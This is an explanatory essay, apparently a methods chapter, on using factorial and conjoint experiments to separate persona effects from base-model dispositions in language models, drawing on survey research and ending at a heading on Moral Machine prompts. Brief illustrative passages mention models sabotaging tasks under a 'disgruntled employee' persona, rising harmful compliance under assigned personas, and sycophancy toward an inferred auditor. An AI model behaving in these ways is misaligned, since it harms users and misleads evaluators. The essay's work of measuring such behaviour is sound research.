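# Separating Persona Effects from Base-Model Dispositions with Factorial Experiments

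## Models, personas and factorial experiments

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its reply to a question depends on its training, any identity the prompt gives it, how the question is worded, and the situation described. Suppose a model playing a ruthless trader commits fraud in a scenario where fraud is profitable. The behavior may have come from the role, the scenario, the combination of the two, or a tendency from training that would appear in any role, and a single transcript isn't enough to determine which.

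Factorial experiments can separate some persona effects from base-model dispositions. The experimenter varies two or more features independently and compares the responses. The design was developed in agricultural and industrial research, and social scientists have used versions of it in surveys since the 1970s to study what influences people's judgements. Language models add a complication that human surveys do not have. Persona and training are not separate factors, because training produces the persona that responds when nobody assigns one.

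### From base model to assistant

Developers make an assistant in two phases. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict how documents continue, using a vast collection of books, news, code and forum conversations. The result is a *base model*. In *post-training*, developers turn the base model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues, preference training on judgements about which of two replies is better, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. A *checkpoint* is a version of the model saved at any stage.

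To predict text well, a model needs some grasp of the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a reference, not knowing that he is after the same job. A plausible continuation has to reflect what each of them wants and knows. The paper uses *persona* for any character that a model can simulate in this way, and a base model can simulate many. It can even act as an assistant if its prompt looks like a transcript of one. Askell and colleagues (2021) prompted a model this way by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's request.

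Post-training makes one character the usual one. According to the formal statement of the persona selection model, pretraining leaves the network with a distribution over personas, and this includes many hypotheses about what "the Assistant" is like: helpful, rude, manipulative. Each training example then works as evidence. If the example pairs an input x with a reply y, training raises the weight of every hypothesis h under which the Assistant would answer x with y, and lowers the weight of the rest, much as in Bayes' rule:

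P(h | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, h) · P(h)

Training still leaves a distribution over versions of the Assistant, so the text of a conversation can shift which version replies. This explains some odd results. A model that learns to use archaic bird names may answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, because a speaker who uses those names is more likely to come from that time. It may state, for example, that the United States has 38 states.

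Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the account covers. At one extreme, the network has its own goals and only plays the Assistant; at the other, it is a neutral simulator, and anything goal-directed in its output belongs to the character. Later evidence supports part of the account. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on third-person stories about human characters and found that the characters' traits could carry over to the assistant. This fits the idea that a model uses the same machinery to represent its assistant and people in fiction. It fits less well with a strict reading of the updating rule, since such stories contain no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like.

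### A prompt with no persona in it

When a prompt assigns no identity, a post-trained model answers as the *assistant persona*, the character that post-training gives it. Researchers often mistakenly treat this prompt as the neutral condition when they measure what a role adds.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) located this character inside three models whose weights are public. They wrote system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) for 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and asked the model the same 240 questions in each role. They averaged the network's internal activations over the responses to get one vector per role, then found the directions along which these vectors varied most. The leading direction ran from bards and ghosts at one end to evaluators and consultants at the other. To locate the default, they asked the same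 questions with no system prompt and with four prompts like "Respond as yourself". On a scale from 0 to 1 between the most extreme roles, the default was 0.03 from the nearer end of the leading direction, and 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the next nine. "No persona" is therefore near one end of the main axis of persona variation, and an experiment should label it as one persona among others.

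The default persona also shifts during conversations. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to fifteen turns and found that models stayed close to their default in coding and writing tasks but drifted well away from it in therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message largely predicted how close the next reply would be to the default. An experimenter who changes only the scenario may therefore also change the persona.

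An *assigned persona*, an identity or set of traits written into the prompt, has the opposite weakness, which is that the model may not adopt it. When Qwen 3 32B was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba's Tongyi Lab had developed it. The experimenter controls the text that assigns the role, but has to measure how fully the model adopts it.

A bare prompt also implies an asker. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that models required to name the answer the default asker would prefer chose the one typical of Democrats 75% of the time. In a small follow-up with six models, presenting the asker as an ordinary American, a retiree or a student doing civics homework changed the answers little. A conservative cue moved them about thirteen times as far as the largest of those shifts. With an empty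 system prompt, the answers can thus depend on both a model persona and an asker that the experimenter did not choose.

### What "disposition" can mean

People who ask how much of a model's behaviour is persona and how much is disposition may mean any of three quantities. We write p(y | m, x) for the probability that checkpoint m gives response y to prompt x.

The simplest quantity is a default rate, p(y | m, x₀), where x₀ is a prompt that assigns no persona. It is easy to measure, but also easy to over-interpret. When Lu and colleagues gave their three models only harmful questions, between 0.5% and 4.5% of the responses were harmful. When the prompt also assigned a persona likely to comply, between 65.3% and 88.5% were. The checkpoints were the same in both conditions, so we couldn't have learned from the default rate alone how often they respond harmfully under such a persona.

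A fuller quantity is the whole pattern of responses, p(y | m, x) for every x in a named set of prompts. Research on *propensities*, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines informally as what a system tends to do rather than what it can do, has moved towards measuring this pattern. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object that a single summary rate depends on the mix of situations in the test. In one of their examples, a model that prefers red must pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference will do that. A model with a mild preference for red would fail nearly all items of the first kind and pass nearly all of the second, so its failure rate could be 80% or 20%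 depending on how many of each the test contains.

Their remedy is to annotate each item with the interval of preferences, from b₁ to b₂, that allows success. They then estimate the model's position θ on the scale from all its passes and failures together, taking the probability of success as proportional to

σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and a sets how sharply success falls away at the edges. Even θ needs a label saying which prompts it came from. In the battery just mentioned, system prompts push the model up and down a scale from −3 to +3 before the scoring starts, and the resulting estimate belongs to the checkpoint and the system prompt together.

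The last quantity is a difference between checkpoints, p(y | m₂, x) − p(y | m₁, x), with the prompt held fixed. For example, Marks and colleagues wrote a user message that offers two tasks, a dice problem if a coin lands heads and a script for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails, and that stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over fifty versions of the message, it favoured whichever side led to the task it preferred, while its base model mostly gave the two sides about even chances. The preference therefore arose during post-training. It also appeared in the user's turn, where the Assistant is not speaking.

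Used without qualification from here on, *disposition* means the pattern: a stable tendency of one checkpoint over a named set of prompts.

The most common kind of study varies only the prompts given to one model. Because m is constant, all the comparisons have the form p(y | m, x₁) − p(y | m, x₂). These comparisons estimate the effects of prompts on that model, but they cannot be used to attribute any behaviour to training. A model whose base version already behaved in a certain way could produce the same table of results as a model that picked up the behaviour in post-training.

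Subtracting the effect of an assigned persona does not isolate the effect of training. Suppose a model sabotages a task in 12% of runs when the prompt makes it a disgruntled employee and in 4% when the prompt assigns no persona. The 4% still reflects a persona, the default assistant, and the extra eight points still reflect training, which set the weights that determine how the model responds to the prompt. Measuring what training contributed requires running the same prompts on more than one checkpoint, as *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does with models before and after post-training.

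### The vocabulary of factorial experiments

A *factor* is a feature that the experimenter varies, and its *levels* are the values it takes. A *cell* is one combination of levels. Take an invented example with two factors. A model reviews a product that has a fault, and the outcome is whether it recommends shipping the product anyway. The persona factor has two levels, no assigned identity and "sales director". The scenario factor also has two, a safety fault and a cosmetic one. That makes four cells, with these probabilities of a recommendation to ship:

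| Persona | Safety fault | Cosmetic fault |
|---|---|---|
| None assigned (assistant persona) | 1% | 33% |
| Sales director | 2% | 50% |

The *main effect* of a factor is the change it makes, averaged over the levels of the other factors. Being a sales director adds 1 point for safety faults and 17 for cosmetic faults, so its main effect is 9 points. Changing the fault from safety to cosmetic has a main effect of 40 points. An *interaction* is a difference in one factor's effect that depends on the level of another, here 17 minus 1, or 16 points. The average of 9 gives both kinds of fault equal weight. If nine faults in ten were safety faults, the average effect of the persona would be under 3 points, even if every cell stayed the same.

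A *full factorial* includes every cell. The coin-flip study is a full factorial because it combines five preferred tasks, five disliked tasks and two ways of assigning them to heads and tails in every possible way, giving 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 messages. Swapping the sides ensures that a general preference for the word "heads" is not mistaken for a preference between tasks.

Full designs grow quickly. Treischl and Wolbring (2022), in *The Past, Present and Future of Factorial Survey Experiments*, a review of 441 publications, point out that seven factors with four levels each already make 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations. A *fractional factorial* runs only a chosen subset, which confounds some effects with others. Suppose the example has a third factor, whether the prompt presents the case as a test or as real use, and the two levels of each factor are coded as −1 and +1. The full design then has eight cells.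 If we run only the four in which the three codes multiply to +1, the persona code always equals the product of the other two. The main effect of persona and the interaction between fault and framing are then the same contrast, and no analysis of those four cells can separate them. Researchers should expect interactions with personas, so they should either choose the fraction with those interactions in mind or run the full design.

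In a *vignette experiment*, the subject judges short descriptions of a situation in which the details vary. In one vignette that Treischl and Wolbring reproduce, a Mr Müller smokes heavily in a top-class restaurant that prohibits smoking. The details that can vary include the type of restaurant, the rule and how much he smokes. In a *conjoint experiment*, the subject rates or chooses between profiles made of randomly varied attributes, usually shown in a table. The two designs are much the same, and their names come mostly from different disciplines. In *Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019) call the fully randomised conjoint a particular type of factorial experiment. Their example varies ten attributes of a presidential candidate, which allows 362,880 different profiles. With 30 profiles each, 503 respondents could see only about 4% of them. Random assignment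 still lets the researcher estimate each attribute's effect averaged over the other attributes, known as the average marginal component effect (AMCE).

### Log odds, and why an interaction depends on the scale

The *odds* of a response are its probability divided by the probability of its alternative, p / (1 − p), and the *log odds* are the logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has odds of 1 and log odds of 0, while a probability of 1% has odds of 1/99 and log odds of about −4.6. Log odds have no floor or ceiling, which makes them convenient for rare behaviour. For a forced choice between answers A and B, Zhou and colleagues compute log p(A) − log p(B) under each of two persona prompts and take the difference as the persona effect.

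On the log-odds scale, the interaction of 16 percentage points in the shipping example disappears. The sales director persona raises the odds of shipping from 1/99 to 2/99 for a safety fault (a probability of 1% to just under 2%) and from 1/2 to 1 for a cosmetic fault (33% to 50%). Both changes double the odds, adding 0.69 to the log odds. If the effect is instead measured as a ratio of probabilities, there is an interaction with the opposite sign, because the persona multiplies the probability of shipping by 1.98 for safety faults and by only 1.5 for cosmetic ones.

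No trick with the numbers is involved. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* sets out the standard definitions. Let p₀₀ be the probability with neither feature present, p₁₀ and p₀₁ the probabilities with one of them, and p₁₁ the probability with both. There is no interaction in percentage points when

p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀ = 0

and none in ratios of probabilities when

(p₁₁ · p₀₀) / (p₁₀ · p₀₁) = 1

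If both equations hold, then (p₁₀ − p₀₀)(p₀₁ − p₀₀) = 0, so at least one factor has no effect when the other is absent. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* makes the general point that if both factors affect the outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one of these two scales. We can therefore say whether the persona effect depends on the scenario only after we have chosen a scale.

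Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, simulate a company that offers its staff mentoring to reduce quitting. Mentoring cuts quitting from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among those on site. The effect is much larger on site in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but larger for remote workers in log odds and relative risk. They advise choosing the scale to suit the decision. A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible should use percentage points, as should a developer who wants to know how many extra harmful actions a persona will cause. Log odds suit someone asking whether a persona has an equally strong effect on models or scenarios with very different starting rates. Either way, the results should include the cell probabilities, so that readers can convert them to whichever scale they need.

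Changing the measurement scale cannot remove a crossover interaction. If a persona raises a behaviour in one scenario and lowers it in another, the two effects will still point in opposite directions on any scale that preserves the order of its values.

### A model is not a sample of respondents

The designs and most of the advice about them come from research on people, and models differ from people in some ways that help and in one that does not. People get bored and tired, and they remember the previous vignette. Researchers usually recommend about seven factors, and respondents in the studies that Treischl and Wolbring reviewed judged nine vignettes each on average. At that rate, it takes about 1,800 people to rate each of the 16,384 combinations once. Each new call to a model starts from only the prompt, provided that the experimenter has switched off any memory feature. The order of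 the combinations therefore cannot matter, and the experimenter can run each one hundreds of times.

A thousand calls to one checkpoint are a thousand draws from one source, which is more like interviewing one person a thousand times than polling a thousand people. Treating those calls as independent is a mistake, and survey researchers have made a milder form of it. Of the studies from 2000 to 2004 in which each person rated several vignettes, 46% published regressions that ignored which ratings came from the same person. By 2015–2018, the share had fallen to 5%. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning a study's size by its number of independent units, such as distinct prompt conditions, and not by the raw number of responses.

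Wording is the unit that most often runs short. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, cites tests in which trivial changes, such as extra spaces or different punctuation, shifted a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. Suppose that the true effect of a persona varies between equally good wordings of the prompt with a standard deviation τ of 10 points, and that an experimenter uses k wordings with n calls per persona for each. For a behaviour with probability p near 50%, the standard error of the average persona effect is roughly

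√( τ²/k + 2p(1 − p)/(kn) )

With five wordings and 1,000 calls each, that comes to 4.6 points. An analysis that pools the calls without accounting for wording would give 1.0. Making ten times as many calls would lower the true figure only to 4.5, while adding ten more wordings would lower it to 2.6.

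## Choices between hypothetical immigrants and political candidates

Conjoint experiments began in marketing, as a way to find out which product features buyers value. Sociologists used a closely related method, the factorial survey. Political scientists took up conjoint experiments much later, after online surveys had made randomisation easy and *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) had defined which causal effects such an experiment can estimate.

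They started from a problem that also affects persona prompts. In an earlier experiment on attitudes to immigration, Brader, Valentino and Suhay varied an immigrant's ethnicity in a news story by changing his face, name and country of origin. Readers may infer things such as education, language and religion from these details, so the experiment could not show which of them had changed opinions. A prompt that turns a model into a ruthless trader similarly combines a job, a temperament and perhaps an attitude to the law. Changing a single word at a time separates these features, but each experiment tests only one. A conjoint experiment avoids both problems.

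### The average marginal component effect

In one of the two experiments that Hainmueller and colleagues analyse, American adults acted as immigration officials. Each saw five pairs of hypothetical immigrants and chose one from each pair to admit. The profiles varied in nine attributes, including education, profession, language skills, country of origin and plans for work.

Suppose we want to know the effect of education. For respondent i, let Yᵢ(a, r, s) be 1 if she would choose an immigrant with education a and remaining attributes r over an opponent with attributes s, and 0 if she would not. These are *potential outcomes*, the answers she would give to every version of the task, although she gives only one of them. The AMCE of moving from education a₀ to education a₁ is

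AMCE(a₁, a₀) = Σ E[Yᵢ(a₁, r, s) − Yᵢ(a₀, r, s)] · p(r, s)

Here E is the average over respondents, the sum runs over every combination of r and s, and p(r, s) is the frequency of that combination, which comes from the *profile distribution*. For each combination of immigrant and opponent, the formula calculates how much more often people would choose the immigrant if only her education changed. It then averages these differences, giving more weight to the combinations that occur more often.

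Nobody can carry out that calculation directly, because it requires answers that respondents did not give. Researchers can still estimate the average because the attributes are randomised. If a computer draws education independently of everything else, immigrants with a degree and immigrants without formal education have the same mix of other attributes and face the same mix of opponents, apart from chance differences. The estimated AMCE is then the share of immigrants with a degree that respondents chose, minus the share of immigrants without formal education that they chose. A linear regression with an indicator for each level of each attribute estimates the effects of all the attributes at once. Neither method assumes anything about how respondents weigh the attributes against each other. Hainmueller and colleagues cluster the standard errors by respondent, because one person's choices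 are not independent of each other.

Across 14,018 profiles, a bachelor's degree raised an immigrant's chance of admission by 18 percentage points compared with no formal education. Needing an interpreter lowered it by 16 points compared with fluent English. Having no plans to look for work lowered it more than any other attribute, while most countries of origin made little difference. These effects are all changes in the same probability, so we can compare them directly.

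The other experiment, on presidential candidates, had only 311 respondents. This was enough to estimate that being Mormon rather than having no religion lowered support for a candidate by 14 points, with a standard error of 3.

### The assumptions and how to check them

The formula can leave out the other pairs that a respondent saw and the position of each profile on the screen only because Hainmueller and colleagues assume that neither affects her answer. They also assume that the researcher assigns the attributes at random and that every combination included in the average has some chance of appearing.

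A researcher can check each of these. To look for carry-over, Hainmueller and colleagues estimated the interpreter penalty separately for each of the five tasks and got figures between 13 and 19 points, a spread that chance could easily produce. If the estimates had differed by more than that, they could have kept only each respondent's first task, but they would have lost most of their data. They also compared the two profile positions, and the penalty was 15 points for the first profile on the screen and 17 for the second. Randomisation holds by design, but a particular sample can still be unbalanced, so they tested whether respondents with more ethnocentric views had seen different immigrant profiles, and found no sign of it.

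The researchers also shuffled the rows of the table between respondents, in case people read only the top few. The interpreter penalty ranged from 10 to 23 points depending on which of the nine rows it appeared in, and the differences were not statistically significant. But with estimates so far apart, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect of row order.

Carry-over is not a concern when each choice is made in a separate call to a language model. Order within a prompt can still matter, because one profile or answer option has to come before the other. The method survey researchers use also works here, which is to randomise the order and compare the estimates for each position.

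The number of attributes also matters. If a profile has too few, respondents guess at what is missing. Bansak and colleagues call this masking, and give the example of voters who see a candidate's liberal position on one policy and assume liberal positions on others. Respondents may stop reading carefully if there are too many attributes. Masking can also occur with persona prompts, even if the model reads every word, because a prompt that names only an occupation may also change the character's apparent age, class or politics.

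### Combinations that could not occur

Independent draws produce some absurd profiles, such as a research scientist who never went to school. A choice involving such a person means very little, so Hainmueller and colleagues restricted the draws. Doctors, research scientists, computer programmers and financial analysts always had some college education, and only immigrants from Iraq, Sudan or Somalia could be fleeing persecution.

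A restriction changes both the calculation and what the result means. Take an invented case with three occupations, in which only people with a college education can be scientists. The cells give the share of immigrants that respondents admit:

| Education | Waiter | Gardener | Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| No college | 40% | 40% | excluded |
| College | 50% | 54% | 80% |

If the three occupations are equally common among graduates, respondents admit 61% of graduates and 40% of the others. Part of this 21-point difference comes from the popularity of scientists rather than from education. The correct method compares graduates with non-graduates within each occupation, then averages the differences of 10 points for waiters and 14 for gardeners to get 12. Scientists are left out because there are no scientists without college to compare them with. The AMCE of education therefore applies only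 to occupations open to people at both education levels.

Experiments that combine personas with scenarios will have the same limit. If the experimenter decides that a primary-school teacher could not plausibly approve a derivatives trade, the estimated difference between the teacher and trader personas covers only situations in which both could appear, and these may be the ones in which the role matters least.

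Hainmueller and colleagues recommend keeping combinations of attributes that are rare but not impossible, such as a woman who works in construction or a French immigrant who once entered the country without authorisation. An experiment can separate two attributes only by breaking the usual link between them. To see whether odd profiles had affected people's answers, the researchers compared respondents who had seen up to three of them with those who had seen four or five and those who had seen six to nine. The pattern of results was similar in all three groups.

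### What the average hides

An AMCE can be accurate as an average without matching the effect in any particular case. In the immigration experiment, being a doctor rather than a janitor added 22 points for immigrants who did not plan to look for work, but only 7 points, which was not distinguishable from zero, for those who already had a contract with an employer.

As with the faulty product, the size of the average effect depends on the mix of cases. If the effects point in opposite directions, so does its sign. Suppose that a persona raises some behaviour by 20 percentage points in scenario A and lowers it by 10 in scenario B. An experiment that uses the two scenarios equally often gives

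0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−10) = +5

If 90% of real cases are like B, the average effect in use is

0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7

Both figures are correct, and the model behaves the same way in both calculations. The sign changes when a third of the cases are like A. A developer who read only the +5 would conclude that the persona makes the behaviour more common, when in practice it makes it rarer.

De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, distinguish the *uniform AMCE*, which gives every profile the same weight, from the *population AMCE*, which weights profiles by their frequency in a target population. Applied to the two scenarios, their formula for the gap between them is

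population AMCE − uniform AMCE = Σ (effect in scenario) × (real share − share in experiment)

which comes to 20 × (0.1 − 0.5) − 10 × (0.9 − 0.5) = −12. If the effect were the same in every scenario, or the experiment already had the real mix, the gap would be zero. Researchers seldom check either condition. When de la Cuesta and colleagues reviewed conjoint studies in political science journals from 2014 to 2018, 88% used the uniform distribution, and fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their choice.

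Their main example is an experiment by Ono and Burden, in which 1,583 respondents each chose between ten pairs of candidates with thirteen attributes. For congressional candidates, being a woman lowered the chance of being chosen by 0.09 percentage points, which is effectively zero. Because the attributes varied independently, two-thirds of the Republican candidates were neutral on abortion or in favour of abortion rights, compared with three of the 296 actual Republican legislators. When de la Cuesta and colleagues weighted the candidates by the characteristics of real legislators, being a woman lowered a candidate's chance by 1.98 points under the Republican distribution and raised it by 5.69 under the Democratic one. The original estimate was near zero because it averaged over many combinations of attributes that are rare among real politicians. Party alone accounted for less than a fifth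 of the gap between the original and Democratic estimates, and the rest came from many small differences in other attributes. For presidential candidates, the reweighting changed little because gender barely interacted with the other attributes.

These figures are less certain than their confidence intervals suggest. Ono and Burden had already collected their data with uniform weights, so de la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a model with all two-way interactions, treated it as the truth, and simulated the experiment they would have preferred to run. Reweighting the actual data gave similar estimates with much wider intervals. For congressional and presidential candidates together, the effect under the Republican distribution was −2.87 points, with an interval from −6.39 to 0.63.

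The loss of precision is a good reason to choose the weights before collecting data. Suppose we have run 500 calls in scenario A and 500 in B, and then want the 10:90 mix. Each call in A gets a weight of 0.2 and each call in B a weight of 1.8. De la Cuesta and colleagues calculate the effective sample size as

(Σw)² / Σw²

which in this case is 1,000² / 1,640, or about 610. The reweighting has cost us the equivalent of 390 calls. With dozens of attributes the loss can be far greater.

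De la Cuesta and colleagues offer three ways to incorporate the target population into an experiment's design. A researcher who knows how often each full combination of attributes occurs can draw whole profiles at those rates. One who knows only the frequencies for each attribute can draw the attributes separately, but must assume that no interaction involves three or more of them. The third design, suited to a study with one main question, gives the levels of the attribute of interest equal frequency, for precision, and draws everything else from the target population. For a study of personas, this would mean using each persona equally often and sampling the scenarios from records of real use.

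Often there is no such record, particularly for situations that have not yet arisen. Researchers can then report the effect under several distributions, as de la Cuesta and colleagues did in a second example that varied how much information voters had about the candidates. For a persona, a table of effects by scenario is even more useful, because readers can weight the scenarios themselves.

### Measuring an interaction without a baseline

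The usual measure of an interaction depends on which levels the researcher treats as the starting point. We can see this by filling in rates for the two scenarios above:

| Persona | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant persona | 10% | 20% |
| Trader | 30% | 10% |

If the baseline is the assistant persona in scenario B, the interaction is 20 − (−10) = 30 points and is assigned entirely to the trader in scenario A, because any combination that includes a baseline level has an interaction of zero by definition. Changing the baseline to the trader in scenario B makes the interaction −30 points and assigns it entirely to the assistant persona in scenario A. With twenty personas and twenty scenarios, a researcher could make different combinations look exceptional just by changing the baseline.

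In *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments*, Egami and Imai (2019) propose a measure without this weakness, the *average marginal interaction effect*. It is the effect of changing both features together minus the average effect of changing each. The trader in A is 10 points above the assistant persona in B. Switching to the trader adds 5 points on average over the two scenarios, and switching from B to A adds 5 on average over the two personas. The average marginal interaction effect is therefore 10 − 5 − 5 = 0.

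That zero is compatible with an interaction of 30 because it compares only two of the four combinations. If the average effects of persona and scenario added up, the trader would show the behaviour in 22.5% of runs in A, and the assistant persona would show it in 12.5% of runs in B. Both actual rates are 7.5 points higher, so neither is more exceptional than the other. The two remaining combinations are 7.5 points lower than the sum would predict. A new baseline adds the same constant to every combination, so the differences between them don't change.

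This property matters for personas because no persona, including the assistant, is a natural baseline. The average marginal interaction effect still depends on the profile distribution because it is calculated by subtracting average effects that depend on that distribution.

### Does a positive AMCE mean that most people approve?

Researchers often summarise a positive AMCE by saying that voters prefer candidates with the attribute. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, object that the AMCE can be positive even when most voters prefer candidates without the attribute and every respondent chooses rationally.

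We can show this with a small electorate that their critics use. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2022), in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, imagine candidates who either have or lack each of three attributes, A, B and C. For 30% of voters, A matters more than anything else, and they want it. The other 70% would rather have a candidate without A, but they care so little that it decides their vote only if the candidates are tied on B and C. With all eight kinds of candidate equally common, having A raises a candidate's chance of a vote by 50 points among the 30% and lowers it by 12.5 points among the rest. The AMCE is

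0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 12.5 = +6.25

The attribute wins votes overall, although 70% of voters would prefer the candidate to be without it.

Both sides agree on the mathematics. Abramson and colleagues proved that when attributes are independent and equally frequent, the AMCE is proportional to a difference in Borda scores, which count how many rivals a voter ranks below a candidate. A stronger preference moves a candidate past more rivals, so the AMCE combines the direction of people's preferences with their strength. Bansak and colleagues extended the proof to any profile distribution, provided the experimenter draws the two profiles in a pair independently.

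They disagree about whether this is a defect. Bansak and colleagues argue that the strength of a preference should count, since real candidates differ in many ways at once. Most voters are right-handed and might well prefer a right-handed candidate if everything else were equal. A measure of majority preference would then make handedness look decisive in elections even though nobody votes on it, while the AMCE of handedness would be close to zero. They also show that the AMCE equals the effect of an attribute on a candidate's expected share of the vote, however varied the voters' preferences are. Of the 82 articles on voting they reviewed, 87% had vote shares or individual vote choices as a key outcome.

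Their defence succeeds for that purpose. The AMCE is suited to finding out whether an attribute wins or loses votes, but not how many people favour it. The vote-share interpretation also requires respondents who represent the voters and profiles that represent the candidates. Since nearly nine in ten of the experiments that de la Cuesta and colleagues reviewed used uniform profiles, the defence applies to fewer published estimates than it might seem to.

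The AMCE of being a woman compares how often a woman and an otherwise identical man would each be chosen over a random opponent, who may be of either sex. It does not measure the probability that a woman beats a man, so a positive AMCE also does not mean that candidates with an attribute would win a direct contest against those without it.

The same caution applies to averages over scenarios. A persona that raises harmful compliance by 40 points in three scenarios out of ten and lowers it by 10 in the other seven has an average effect of +5 points, even though it reduces harmful compliance in most scenarios. Survey researchers usually cannot separate an effect's direction from its strength. Bansak and colleagues conclude that typical conjoint data are too sparse to estimate the fraction of voters who prefer an attribute, because each person judges so few profiles. Repeated calls to a language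 model provide enough data to easily estimate the share of scenarios in which the persona raises the behaviour, and this share belongs in the results next to the AMCE.

### A test against real votes

All of these estimates concern what people say they would choose. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared such answers with real decisions. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether to naturalise individual immigrants. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant, then voted by secret ballot. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. Education and degree of integration had small effects, and age, sex and years in the country had almost none.

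In 2014 the researchers surveyed 1,979 Swiss citizens from the same municipalities. They analysed those aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such referendums. Each respondent completed ten tasks in one of five randomly assigned formats. The tasks described applicants using the same seven kinds of information as the leaflets. Four formats showed one or two applicants, in a paragraph or a table, and respondents could accept or reject each applicant. In the fifth format, respondents had to choose one of two applicants in a table. The researchers later gave this forced choice to students and staff at a university in Zurich.

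The table below compares survey estimates of 21 attribute effects with the effects in the referendums. The correlation is between two sets of predicted rejection rates for the real applicants, one based on the survey estimates and the other on the referendum estimates.

| Format | Average gap (points) | Largest gap (points) | Correlation | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
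| Two applicants, table | 2 | 9 | 0.75 | 56% |
| Two applicants, table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.58 | not possible |
| Two applicants, paragraph | 3 | 15 | 0.49 | 63% |
| One applicant, table | 5 | 19 | 0.49 | 70% |
| One applicant, paragraph | 4 | 17 | 0.44 | 72% |
| Forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | 0.23 | not possible |

The paired table without a forced choice came closest, with an average gap of 2 points, and almost exactly reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants. But the average gap makes the other formats look better than they were. Many of the true effects were near zero, so a format could miss the one large effect and still have a small average gap. For example, the single paragraph had an average gap of only 4 points but showed no statistically significant effect of origin. The correlations separate the formats more clearly.

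The single paragraph did surprisingly badly, given that it looked the most like the real leaflet. Hainmueller and colleagues think respondents made less effort with single profiles. Accepting every applicant without reading pulls all the estimated effects towards zero, and this was most common with single profiles. Respondents who saw pairs also spent about 60% more time on their decisions, without complaining more about the survey's length or difficulty. The study did not test this explanation directly, but the penalty for origin was generally smaller in formats where more respondents accepted everyone.

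The same forced-choice format gave different results in the university sample. Students and staff did not penalise applicants from Turkey or Yugoslavia, but penalised Germans by 10 points and Austrians by 8. Anyone relying on that sample would have missed the main finding of the referendums. It would be a similar mistake to measure a persona effect in one language model checkpoint and assume that it holds in another.

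Even the best format underestimated the overall rejection rate, predicting that voters would reject about 21% of the real applicants when they had rejected 37%. A survey can therefore give a good estimate of how much an attribute changes a decision without giving a good estimate of how often people make that decision. Likewise, an AI developer could reliably estimate how much a persona adds to a harmful behaviour without knowing how common the behaviour is in real use.

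In some ways this was a hard test. More than ten years separated the referendums from the survey, and people may hide prejudice from a researcher that they would express in a secret ballot. But few real decisions resemble a survey task so closely. Voters judged strangers from a short written description. The researchers knew what it contained, so they could give respondents the same facts in the same order and attribute the real votes to those facts with some confidence. For most decisions, researchers don't have a full record of the information people used. An employer, for example, may meet the applicant before deciding. The later section on hiring covers the studies that compare employers' survey answers with what they do.

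## Moral Machine dilemmas put to language models

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known conjoint experiment on moral choices. Visitors to a public website decided whether a driverless car with failed brakes should stay on course or swerve, when someone would die either way. The researchers collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Others have since turned these dilemmas into prompts for dozens of language models, and one group added personas. Comparing these studies shows how much a persona can change a model's answers, and how easily a flaw in the scenarios can look like a moral preference.

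### The experiment on people

For each of 13 accidents, visitors saw pictures of two possible outcomes and clicked on the one they preferred. The scenarios varied nine attributes. Six described the characters: human or pet, many or few, young or elderly, male or female, fit or overweight, and high or low in social status. The other three were whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the car would spare passengers or pedestrians, and whether it had to swerve.

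Awad and colleagues estimated an AMCE of 0.49 for being young rather than elderly, so visitors spared the younger group about three times in four. This was one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

Almost half a million visitors also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics greatly affected any preference or reversed one. For example, men and women both preferred to spare women, but women did so more strongly. The visitors chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries, but their answers give a benchmark for personas. A model that imitated these groups accurately would change its answers only slightly from one persona to another.

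### From pictures to prompts

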